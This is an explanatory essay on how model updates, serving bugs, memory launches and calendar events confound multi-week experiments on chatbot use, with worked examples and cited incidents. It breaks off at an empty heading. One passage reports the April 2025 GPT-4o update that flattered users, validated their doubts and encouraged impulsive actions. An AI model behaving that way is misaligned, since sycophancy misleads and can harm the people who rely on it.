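# Model updates and calendar events as confounds in multi-week experiments on AI use

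## Why does it matter on which dates an AI use study runs?

In a multi-week experiment on AI use, researchers ask people to use a chatbot or another AI system regularly for several weeks and measure along the way, for example, how lonely they feel, how much they depend on the system, or what they think about a political question. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to have a short conversation with an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had 3,160 people use a chatbot for eight weeks. For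 some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.

Researchers run these studies for weeks partly to see how effects change over time, which they cannot learn from a single session. Dependence on a chatbot might grow with use, level off after two weeks, or fade as the novelty wears off.

Events outside a multi-week study can affect its results. The company behind the chatbot may alter it in week 3, and an election, a holiday or an exam period may arrive in week 5. If all the participants began on the same Monday, each of these events reaches them at the same point in their participation. If dependence then rises after week 5, the researcher cannot tell whether it rose because of five weeks of use or because of something else that happened that week.

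### What random assignment protects

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a standard textbook, defines an experiment as a study in which someone deliberately introduces an intervention to observe its effects. It defines an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people over the same period without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, because nobody can both use a chatbot and not use it in the same month.

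Researchers usually assign treatments at random, with a coin toss or its computer equivalent. The groups then resemble each other on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Without random assignment, the difference may come from a confound. A confound is something that changes together with the cause under study, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of that cause. Shadish and colleagues give the example of education and income. If intelligent people both study longer and earn more, someone who compares incomes may attribute to schooling a difference that intelligence caused.

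Randomisation protects a study from confounds only in the comparison that the researchers randomised. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a warmer or colder version of the model, so the warm and cold groups can be compared with some confidence. But when researchers report that participants *changed over the month*, whatever version they had, they are comparing a group with its own earlier self. Randomisation doesn't protect that comparison, because chance didn't decide which week came first.

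That comparison is called the one-group pretest-posttest design, and Campbell and Stanley presented it as a "bad example" in their 1963 guide *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Researchers often make the same comparison within a good randomised trial without pointing it out. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to nine combinations of text or voice and conversation topic, and found that loneliness fell slightly across all of them over the four weeks (a coefficient of −0.02, with loneliness measured on a four-point scale). Socialising with real people also fell. Because every participant used a chatbot, they warned that holidays or seasonal changes could account for both. The result had a p-value below 0.0001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out a seasonal effect.

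Their caution looks right in view of an earlier experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which lasted a week. Loneliness fell by 0.92 points a day among people in the chatbot condition, and by 1.42 points a day in the control condition. With the chatbot users alone to look at, the researchers would have had seven days of steady improvement and an obvious but wrong explanation for it. (They also measured loneliness just before and just after each conversation, and the drop they found there, from about 37 points to about 31, does not depend on the day-by-day trend.)

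Even a small disturbance can matter, because the effects these studies look for are often small. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. Kalla could detect an effect this small because other participants used an unmodified chatbot. A news story about the economy could easily move opinion by more than a point in eight weeks, and a simple before-and-after comparison could not have separated that change from the chatbot's effect.

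### Two clocks

Two measures of time run through any such study. *Exposure time* is the time since a participant began using the AI in the study. This is the "elapsed time" whose effect the researchers are after. *Calendar time* is the actual date, which all participants share whatever day they started. A *cohort* is the set of participants who start in the same calendar week. If the week in which someone starts counts as exposure week 0, then:

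calendar week = starting week + exposure week

Someone who starts in calendar week 10 reaches exposure week 3 in calendar week 13.

Statisticians who work on medical trials use a slightly different form of the same identity. *Fixed-Effects Models for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Cluster Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Trials* (2026) gives exposure time as *d* = *j* − *z* + 1, where *j* is the current period and *z* is the period in which treatment began. The 1 is added only because the count starts at one. This literature developed around the stepped-wedge trial, in which groups such as hospital wards all start without the treatment and switch to it on different dates, so on any date some wards have had it longer than others.

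When everyone in a trial starts in the same week, exposure time and calendar time are equivalent, as Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024) point out in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*. Adding exposure time to the shared starting week gives the date for every participant.

The distinction is still worth keeping because some effects vary with exposure time and others with the calendar date. Lee and colleagues give medical examples. Doctors on a ward may get better at administering a new treatment the longer they have been doing it, while a programme against heat stroke may do more good in the hot months. In a chatbot study, the effects of fading novelty and growing attachment depend on exposure time, while those of a software release or an election depend on the calendar date.

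### Changes to the chatbot and changes around it

Calendar time can disturb a study by way of the chatbot or by way of the participants' surroundings.

A *model update* is any change to the AI system that participants use. The system includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that produce its answers), the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), the routing of requests between models, the memory of earlier conversations, the tools the model can call and the software that serves it. An update is *silent* if the provider doesn't announce it and keeps the product's name. Whether or not it is silent, an update between week 2 and week 6 means that participants receive a different treatment under the same label.

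A *calendar shock* is an event or season outside the AI system that shifts outcomes or AI use on particular dates by changing participants' lives.

Treatments do change in the middle of trials, sometimes because the researchers change them. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot, which ran in May and June 2024 and was completed by 81 people. During the trial, the researchers had to retrain the model that gave the counselling, and the chatbot temporarily lost access to the food diaries it relied on. The analysis compared averages from the first and last weeks, when participants may have been counselled by different versions of the model. These researchers knew about the retraining because they did it, but those who study a commercial product may not know when it changes. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an observational study of people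 who use the companion service Character.AI, drew on chat histories from November 2022 to January 2025 and could only list changes to the platform during that period as a limitation.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish factors that change the outcome directly from factors that change the effect of the treatment. An exam period can do both. It may make students anxious whether or not they use a chatbot, and it may also make them rely on the chatbot more, so that a week of use affects them more than it would during the holidays. A model update almost entirely changes the effect of the treatment, since it reaches participants through the chatbot.

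The general problem is much older than chatbots. Campbell and Stanley listed the rival explanations that can make a before-and-after difference misleading, and three of their names are still in use:

- *History* covers events between the first and second measurement, other than the treatment.
- *Maturation* covers processes inside the participants that run with the passage of time, such as growing older, more tired or more bored.
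- *Instrumentation* covers changes in the measuring instrument, or in the people who do the observing and scoring.

Campbell and Stanley illustrate history with a 1940 classroom study in which France fell while students were reading Nazi propaganda. The students' attitudes changed, and Campbell and Stanley thought the fall of France was a more likely cause than the reading. They also counted seasons and institutional timetables as history, noting that optimism might vary with the time of year and anxiety with the examination schedule. In their view, an event is a plausible rival explanation only if it reached most of the group. In an AI study, a national news story or an update sent to all users would meet that condition. They also held that history becomes a more plausible explanation as the time between measurements grows. They were willing to call it a trivial worry in an experiment lasting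 an hour or two, but it is a more serious one in a study lasting eight weeks.

Maturation could affect these studies because people who volunteer for a study of loneliness at a low moment may well feel better a month later, whether or not they use a chatbot. Instrumentation can now take a new form because researchers use language models to score transcripts. Fang and colleagues, for example, had one rate how much participants disclosed about themselves. If a team scored each week's conversations as they came in, using a commercial model that changed halfway through the study, the ratings could shift even if the participants didn't change. For graded essays, Campbell and Stanley suggested shuffling the early and late ones together and having them graded by someone who didn't know which came first. The same method would work for transcripts.

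A model update does not fit any of the three names neatly. History means events other than the treatment, but an update changes the treatment itself. Shadish and colleagues wrote that their lists of threats were "not divinely ordained" and that people can find a field's threats better with inside knowledge of it than with an abstract list. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds the term *model version drift* to the inherited list.

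### Why a single starting date defeats the analysis

The difficulty can be put exactly. Let *f*(*s*) be the effect of having used the AI for *s* weeks, and let *g*(*t*) be the combined effect of everything tied to the date *t*, including updates, holidays and news. Suppose the two simply add. If everyone starts in calendar week *c*, then in exposure week *s* the date is always *c* + *s*, and the average score that week, apart from the starting level and random noise, is

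*f*(*s*) + *g*(*c* + *s*)

Each week of the study supplies one number, which is the sum of two unknown effects, one from AI use and one from the calendar. Adding any pattern over time to one effect and subtracting it from the other leaves every weekly total unchanged. If scores rise by half a point a week, the whole rise could come from use or from the calendar. Use could also raise scores by two points a week while the calendar lowers them by one and a half. All three explanations predict the same data.

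A larger sample reduces the random error in the estimate of *f* + *g*, but it does not help separate *f* from *g*. A study of ten million people would be no better than a study of fifty at showing how much of the sum comes from each part.

When all participants start on the same date, a regression's columns for exposure week are identical to its columns for calendar week. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in the last period of a stepped-wedge trial, when every ward has the treatment. The column for the treatment effect in that period is identical to the column for the period, so they have to set the effect to zero by convention before they can fit the model. In a study with one starting date and no comparison group, this problem occurs in every week.

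*Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (2026) proves a closely related point. Data from a period in which everyone is treated can show only the differences between the effects of different lengths of exposure. If everyone started together, they all have the same length of exposure in any given week, so that week provides no information about the effect of exposure.

Analysts can separate the effect of use from the effect of the calendar by making assumptions about how each changes over time, but those assumptions can be wrong. An analyst might assume, for example, that the effect of use grows smoothly and that the calendar adds a single jump on a known date. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week on a 100-point scale. The rise came mostly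 from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Participation in a study can therefore itself produce a sudden late jump, and an analyst who had ruled that out would have looked for a software release to explain it. If an update was silent, the analyst also has no known date to put into the statistical model.

### Nine scores and a straight line

A small example shows how large the error can be. Researchers take a dependence score at the start of a study and then every week up to week 8. Suppose that use truly adds 0.5 points a week, and that the provider updates the chatbot so that scores are 3 points higher from week 5 on. Leaving out random noise, and counting from the starting score, the numbers are:

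| Exposure week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from use | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Points from the update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The researchers fit a straight line by least squares, the standard method. Its slope comes from multiplying each score by its week's distance from the middle week (week 4), adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the squared distances. The distances run from −4 to 4, so their squares add up to 60.

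The points from use lie on a line with slope 0.5, so they contribute 0.5 to the fitted slope. The update contributes 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 60 = 30/60 = 0.5. The fitted slope is therefore 1.0 points a week, twice the true slope.

The line accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the nine scores, so most researchers would see no problem with the fit. If they extended the line to half a year of use, they would predict a rise of about 25 points, but the true rise, with no further updates, would be 16. Comparing only the first and last scores doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a rise of 7 points over eight weeks, of which use produced 4.

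The error depends on when the change comes. A lasting 3-point update adds the most to the slope, 0.5, near the middle of the study, and only 0.2 if it arrives in week 1 or week 8. A disturbance that raises scores by 3 points for a single week, as a news story might, does not change the slope if it falls in week 4, but raises it by 0.2 in week 8 and lowers it by 0.2 in week 0. If the week-5 update had lowered scores by 3 points, it would have exactly cancelled the effect of use. The researchers would then have found a slope of zero and reported that using the chatbot for eight weeks has no effect on dependence.

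Counting conversations instead of weeks doesn't solve this problem, because the number of conversations also grows with exposure time and so is mixed up with the date in the same way. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the relationship-seeking versions of their model 0.17 points less engaging with each session. Participants had one session every weekday, so this is also a decline of 0.17 points per weekday.

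People differ in how much they talk to a chatbot within the same week, and that variation is not tied to the date. But participants choose how much they talk. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, average use ranged from about one minute a day to nearly 28, and the heavier users were lonelier at the end, even after accounting for how lonely they had been at the start. Long conversations may have made them lonelier, or a bad month may have made them both lonelier and more inclined to talk.

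## What changes in a deployed chatbot over a few weeks?

Updates disrupt a study more when providers make them often and when each one changes the chatbot's behaviour a lot. In an early comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the models' behaviour had changed substantially in those three months, as recounted in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026). Many companies now publish notes when they change a model, partly because researchers found such drift. They disclose changes to system prompts less consistently, according to *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), so even someone who reads every release note will miss some changes.

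### What a provider can change without changing the name

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the weights of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week used the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and then the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

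Users could notice the change in tone, but OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, an eight-week study starting on an arbitrary date would have had an 80 per cent chance of including at least one update if the updates came at even intervals, and about 55 per cent if they came at random. For a four-week study, the chances would have been 40 and 33 per cent. These figures cover only the changes that OpenAI considered major.

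A new version doesn't reach everyone on the same date. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users, who could include study participants, and compares their reactions with those of other users. In April 2025, these early users seemed to like a sycophantic model, which is one reason OpenAI released it.

Providers can change a *system prompt* faster than they can change a model's weights. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant, telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3 per cent drop on one of them, and removed the line on 20 April, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users had little chance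 of spotting the cause, because Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, on the same day it added the line. Anyone who noticed a difference would have blamed the new model, but the line also applied to the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The *effort setting* controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April. It told users about the change in a dialog box and later added start-up notices and a selector, but most users kept the medium default. Researchers who had followed Claude Code users through March would have studied a weaker treatment from 4 March on, even though every participant had seen the announcement.

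A third change in the same weeks affected the conversation history that Claude Code sends back to the model. From 26 March, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The model became forgetful and repetitive, for reasons users could not see, until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The bug affected only people who left a session and came back to it, so in an experiment, participants' own habits would have determined who received the faulty version.

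Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes had reached different users on different dates, and together they looked like a general decline. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Outside researchers, with far fewer conversations, would have been even less likely to work out what had happened.

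A *router* decides which model or server handles a request, and users normally cannot see its choice. Anthropic disclosed in an incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), that a bug had degraded a small percentage of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with more requests affected from 29 August. The bug misrouted requests to servers meant for very long conversations. At the worst hour, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

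Kellogg (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the routing was also "sticky", so a session that had gone to the wrong server kept going there. As a result, some people had whole conversations with the wrong configuration while others noticed nothing. If the bug had struck requests at random, nearly every regular user would have had a few odd answers.

The other faults in that period were in the *serving software*, which runs the model and turns its calculations into text. One put odd characters or broken code into some outputs. Another, on one type of chip, disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next words. According to Anthropic's incident report, a separate bug affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, so Sonnet 4 users were exposed to at least two faults at once for about ten days. Anthropic's internal checks missed the problems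 at first, and The Decoder reported that the company identified them only after many users complained. The first fault had been running for about a month when Anthropic opened a public incident.

Chatbots with search and tools can change even when the provider does nothing, because the web changes. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, gave Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro access to web search during the campaign and asked which candidate voters trusted more on the economy. In the days before 15 September, it mostly hedged and added that recent polls favoured Kamala Harris. In the days after, it sometimes said that most voters preferred her and sometimes that voters were split. Without search, the same model kept referring vaguely to "the Democratic candidate". A user may see which pages a chatbot consulted, but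 not what the same search would have returned a week earlier.

Providers also place *filters* around a model to block or redirect certain requests. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) introduced AI Watchman, a system that uses more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics to track what models refuse to discuss. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, AI Watchman recorded more refusals from GPT-5 on prompts about abortion. The rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler, who describe the episode, do not claim that the debate caused it. But if providers do adjust their models in response to the news, a model update and a calendar event will tend to occur in the same week, and a study of opinions on abortion would be exposed to both at once.

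### Five chatbots over thirty days

Companies write up only the incidents somebody noticed, so those incidents are a biased sample. Vasilyev looked for changes more systematically, using the ordinary consumer chat pages that study participants would use. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he ran the same two prompts twice a day on five configurations: Mistral's Vibe in its Think mode, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, and Claude Opus 5 at high and maximum effort.

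One prompt listed 40 actions by the last four US presidential administrations, to be scored from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect. The other listed 15 hypothetical reforms, to be scored from 1 to 5. Each score came with a confidence rating and a short comment. The runs produced 16,500 judgements over 30 days. Each run used a new temporary chat so that earlier conversations could not affect the answers.

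The repeated runs show how much a chatbot's answers vary when nothing has changed. Two runs of the same prompt on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Gemini and the Claude models, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of items each day. For every model except Mistral, answers 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers one day apart.

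The changes came in steps. Vasilyev identified three during the month, which together affected four of the five configurations, all except Gemini.

| Chatbot | Measure | Usual | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Length of comments (characters) | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | Score for reforms (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.41 |
| Sonnet 5 | How contested it rated the reforms (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.49 |
| Mistral | Length of comments on actions (characters) | 30.8 | 89.5 |
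| Mistral | Size of scores for actions, ignoring sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Mistral | Confidence about actions (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Opus 5, high effort | Size of scores for actions, ignoring sign | 2.80 | 2.04 |
| Opus 5, high effort | Actions given a score of zero | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Opus 5, maximum effort | Size of scores for actions, ignoring sign | 2.89 | 1.97 |
| Opus 5, maximum effort | Actions given a score of zero | 2.5% | 14.3% |

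Vasilyev asked the Claude models every day when their training knowledge ended. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered the end of August 2026. On those days its comments were longer, and it rated the reforms as less important and less contested, though its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. Vasilyev concluded that Anthropic had probably served a different model or configuration under the same name. The model served on those days was not the later Sonnet 5.5, which gave June 2026 as its cutoff. A user could have discovered the change only by asking the model about itself.

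Vasilyev used a permutation test to check whether the difference was luck. He excluded one day on which Sonnet had given both answers, leaving 29 days. There are 475,020 ways to pick six days out of 29, and the test counts how many of them give a difference as large as the one observed. For comment length, fewer than one in 10,000 did.

The test treats the days as interchangeable, which favours finding an effect, because neighbouring days tend to resemble each other and these six were close together. The events of 22 September, in the middle of the episode, are better evidence. Sonnet answered "January 2026" again for that one day, and both the length of its comments and its ratings of contestedness returned to normal, then departed from it again the next day. Slow drift is unlikely to produce such a brief return.

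On 27 September, day 15 of the study, the "incognito" mode in the Mistral interface became "Temporary chat", and the separate Think option disappeared a day later. Mistral was moving accounts to a new product, and it doesn't state which model runs the new version of Think. The chatbot's comments on the actions became almost three times as long, its confidence fell by more than a point, and its scores became milder and moved closer to those of the other chatbots. All eight quantities that Vasilyev compared shifted, and for five of them the ranges of daily values before and after the switch did not overlap. The daily averages show a single drop on day 15, whereas a permutation test alone could not have distinguished a sudden switch from a month of gradual change.

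Starting on 14 September, Mistral moved accounts in phases. In a study where participants used their own accounts, each might have switched on a different day, and the researchers would have had to ask every participant what their screen looked like.

On 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September, Opus 5 became much more neutral at both effort settings. It gave far more scores of zero, used words such as "uncertain" and "contested" about twice as often, and reported less confidence. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev does not know the cause. Throughout the episode, Opus 5 gave the same answer about its knowledge cutoff, its comments kept their usual length, and Anthropic's published system prompt did not change.

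This case needs more caution than the others because Vasilyev picked out the five unusual days by looking at the data, and the oddest days in any month will differ from the rest. He therefore split the month at the release date, comparing all nine days before the release with all 21 days from the release onward. Eleven of twelve measures still differed at the 5 per cent level. This split also gives a more conservative estimate of the difference. At high effort, the average score for actions was about 2.38 before the release and 2.81 afterwards, a gap of 0.43 points rather than the 0.77 from the hand-picked days. He could have chosen other dates, but most of the p-values are small enough to remain significant after correcting for a handful of alternatives.

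Vasilyev concludes that the judgements are fairly robust, which seems right for his purpose. Different chatbots gave the same action opposite signs only about 4 per cent of the time, and all of them ranked the four administrations in the same order. The month's changes would have had little effect on a study that only needed to know which side a chatbot took. They might have mattered more in a study of persuasion or trust, since a chatbot's confidence and the length of its explanations could both affect how people respond to it.

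Thirty days and five configurations, three of them from one company, are too few to estimate a general rate of change. Vasilyev used one English prompt for each list and identified the three episodes afterwards, so he may have missed smaller changes, which some researchers look for in the probabilities a model gives to individual words. He measured what the chatbots wrote, and nobody knows how much any of these changes would have affected readers.

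### Four months and thirty-six weeks

Cen and colleagues asked twelve models more than 12,000 questions about the US election, on a near-daily schedule from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They used programming interfaces (APIs) because consumer chatbots limited the number of questions and adapted their answers to earlier chats. They tested nine models as the companies supplied them and connected the other three to Google Search.

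To compare thousands of free-text answers, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer lay from that model's average answer to the same question. For two embeddings **u** and **v** the distance is

1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A lasting change in the model shows up as a step in this distance.

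Three steps stood out, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October step has a known explanation. The name "gpt-4o" began to point to a version from August instead of one from May. The September steps appeared even in models without internet access, so news about the election cannot have reached them directly. These models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had requested by a dated version number. The changes in wording were mild, but the same small shift recurred across many questions. For example, when asked to forecast the vote, Claude went from explaining that an accurate prediction was impossible to apologising that it could not make one.

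The step on 3 September appeared in several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day by chance, so the researchers' own software may have caused the step. The Perplexity model in the study also changed version that day, which suggests that somebody was editing the setup. If so, the step is an example of what Campbell and Stanley called instrumentation, where a change in the measuring instrument affects the results. Researchers therefore need to track changes to their own software as well as to the models.

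*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp et al., 2026) put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI once a week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. These shifts often coincided with new releases. They were slower and smaller than Mistral's one-day change, but they recur as providers release new models, and an eight-week study will often include a release.

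None of these projects involved study participants, but *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed four weeks of repeated conversations between people and GPT-4.1 from an earlier user study. For each week, it estimated how likely the model was to respond in a given way to a user in a given state. When users expressed inner distress, the probability that the model set a boundary, pushed back or referred them elsewhere rose by 3.7 percentage points a week. The users' states did not detectably change over the month, so they do not explain the shift.

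All the significant trends were linear, which the paper takes as a sign that the changes built up steadily, but four weekly values cannot establish that. Suppose a probability is level in weeks 1 and 2, then jumps and stays at the new level in weeks 3 and 4. A straight line fitted to these values has a slope of 0.4 times the jump, and the curved part of the fit is exactly zero. A single jump of about 9 points in the middle of the month would have given the same result as a steady rise of 3.7 points a week. OpenAI could have altered the model in week 3, or the model could have responded differently as its conversations with each person went on.

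### Memory ties the chatbot to time in the study

A memory feature makes the second of those explanations a permanent part of the product. OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users in February 2024 and describes its development in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). At first ChatGPT stored specific facts, such as a user's job or preferred format for meeting notes. From 10 April 2025 it could also draw on all of a user's past chats. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT becomes more useful the more a person uses it. Metaxa and Engler note that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others have since added their own memory features.

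Most treatments stay the same from week 1 to week 8, though the dose may accumulate, but a chatbot with memory changes over that time, and differently for each participant. More stored context makes its answers more personal. It can also shift the views a model expresses, and memory amplifies this shift, according to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026). If memory works the same way throughout a study, this accumulation of context is part of what continued use does to people, and researchers will usually want to include it in the effect of exposure time.

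The launch of a memory feature is another matter, because it happens on a date. Suppose that a provider switches memory on in calendar week *L*, and that a participant already had *p* weeks of chats before joining the study in week *c*. With *f* again for the effect of use and *g* for the effect of the calendar, the expected change in that person's score after *s* weeks is

*f*(*s*) + *g*(*c* + *s*) before week *L*

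*f*(*s*) + *g*(*c* + *s*) + *m*(*p* + *s*) from week *L* on

where *m* is the extra effect of a chatbot that can draw on that much history. This term appears on a calendar date, but its size depends on how long the person has used the chatbot. It fits into neither *f* nor *g*, and the simple sum of the two no longer describes the data.

If the launch comes in the fifth week of an eight-week study, a new user's chatbot goes overnight from using no past chats to using five weeks of them, and that history grows to eight weeks by the end of the study. For someone with two years of earlier chats, the same launch adds about 109 weeks of history at once. The remaining three weeks increase that history by only about 3%, so this user's treatment stays nearly constant after the launch.

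The date of the step also varies with a user's subscription and country. The April 2025 version went first to people on the paid Plus and Pro plans, and Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reported that the European Economic Area and the UK were among the places excluded. Free users received a lighter version from 3 June. Users could see the new setting and turn it off, and anyone who had already opted out of memory stayed out. The change was easy to miss, since the closest thing to an official announcement that the programmer Willison (2025) could find in May was a post on Twitter.

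Temporary chats do not use memory, so they are a sensible choice for a researcher like Vasilyev who wants clean repetitions. But daily checks run in them cannot detect any change in memory.

Several of these changes can fall within one short study. In a four-week study of paying ChatGPT users in the United States that began on Monday 7 April 2025, access to past chats would have arrived in the first week, the sycophantic GPT-4o in the third, and the rollback in the fourth. The changes might also have interacted, since OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

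## How do people react when their chatbot changes?

An update biases a multi-week study only if it changes an outcome the researchers measure in people, such as loneliness or dependence. Most of the evidence that updates do this comes from public posts written around the time of large, visible changes. The rest comes from experiments in which people imagined an update or gave up AI for a while.

### Replika and the removal of erotic role-play

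On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". In late March the company let people who had signed up before February restore the old version.

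For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the removal, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the share that were negative rose from about 25 to 38 per cent. There was no such rise in the same weeks of 2022. Comparing the two years, the researchers estimated the extra rise in the negative share at 12 percentage points. Posts containing mental-health terms rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the total.

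The 12-point difference is 1.1 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large, but the standard deviation is of the forum's daily figures, so it doesn't measure how much any one person's mood changed. The number of posts a day also quadrupled, so many of the people writing in February may not have been writing in January. The software that sorted the posts also made mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad, they found explicit sadness in 65, and 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion.

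De Freitas and colleagues acknowledged that forum data could not establish cause, so they also ran a randomised experiment with 320 users of AI companions. Some imagined an update that left their companion unchanged, and others imagined one that made it cold and rejecting. Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 in the first group and 51 in the second. Among participants who were also told they could go back to the old version, the averages were 16 and 39. Random assignment makes these comparisons sound, but participants were predicting their feelings about a change that the researchers had described to them, whereas someone in a real study might not notice the change at all.

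A newer study by De Freitas and his team, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, added the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article (Boles, 2026), reports that the team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 per cent on those for ChatGPT. The starting figure for Replika is about half that in the 2024 paper, which covers the same event. The measured increase evidently depends a good deal on how researchers select and classify the posts.

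### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, brought it back within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the replacement. Emotional attachment appeared in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One person, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Thirteen per cent of the posts described depending on the model for work or other tasks.

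Users campaigned for months to keep GPT-4o. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent cited trust or the continuity of a relationship and 31 per cent cited its style and the quality of its answers. Posting increased after OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 29 January 2026, two weeks before removing it. In a study running at the time, participants' scores could have started to shift after the announcement, while the chatbot was still the same.

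These three studies show what some people felt and why, but not how common the feeling was, because everyone who used the hashtag had chosen to speak up. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study were about one for every 80,000 weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025. Many other people may have minded without posting. Still, an experiment with a thousand ordinary users would probably include none of the protesters, while one that recruited people with AI companions might include many.

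### Less dramatic updates

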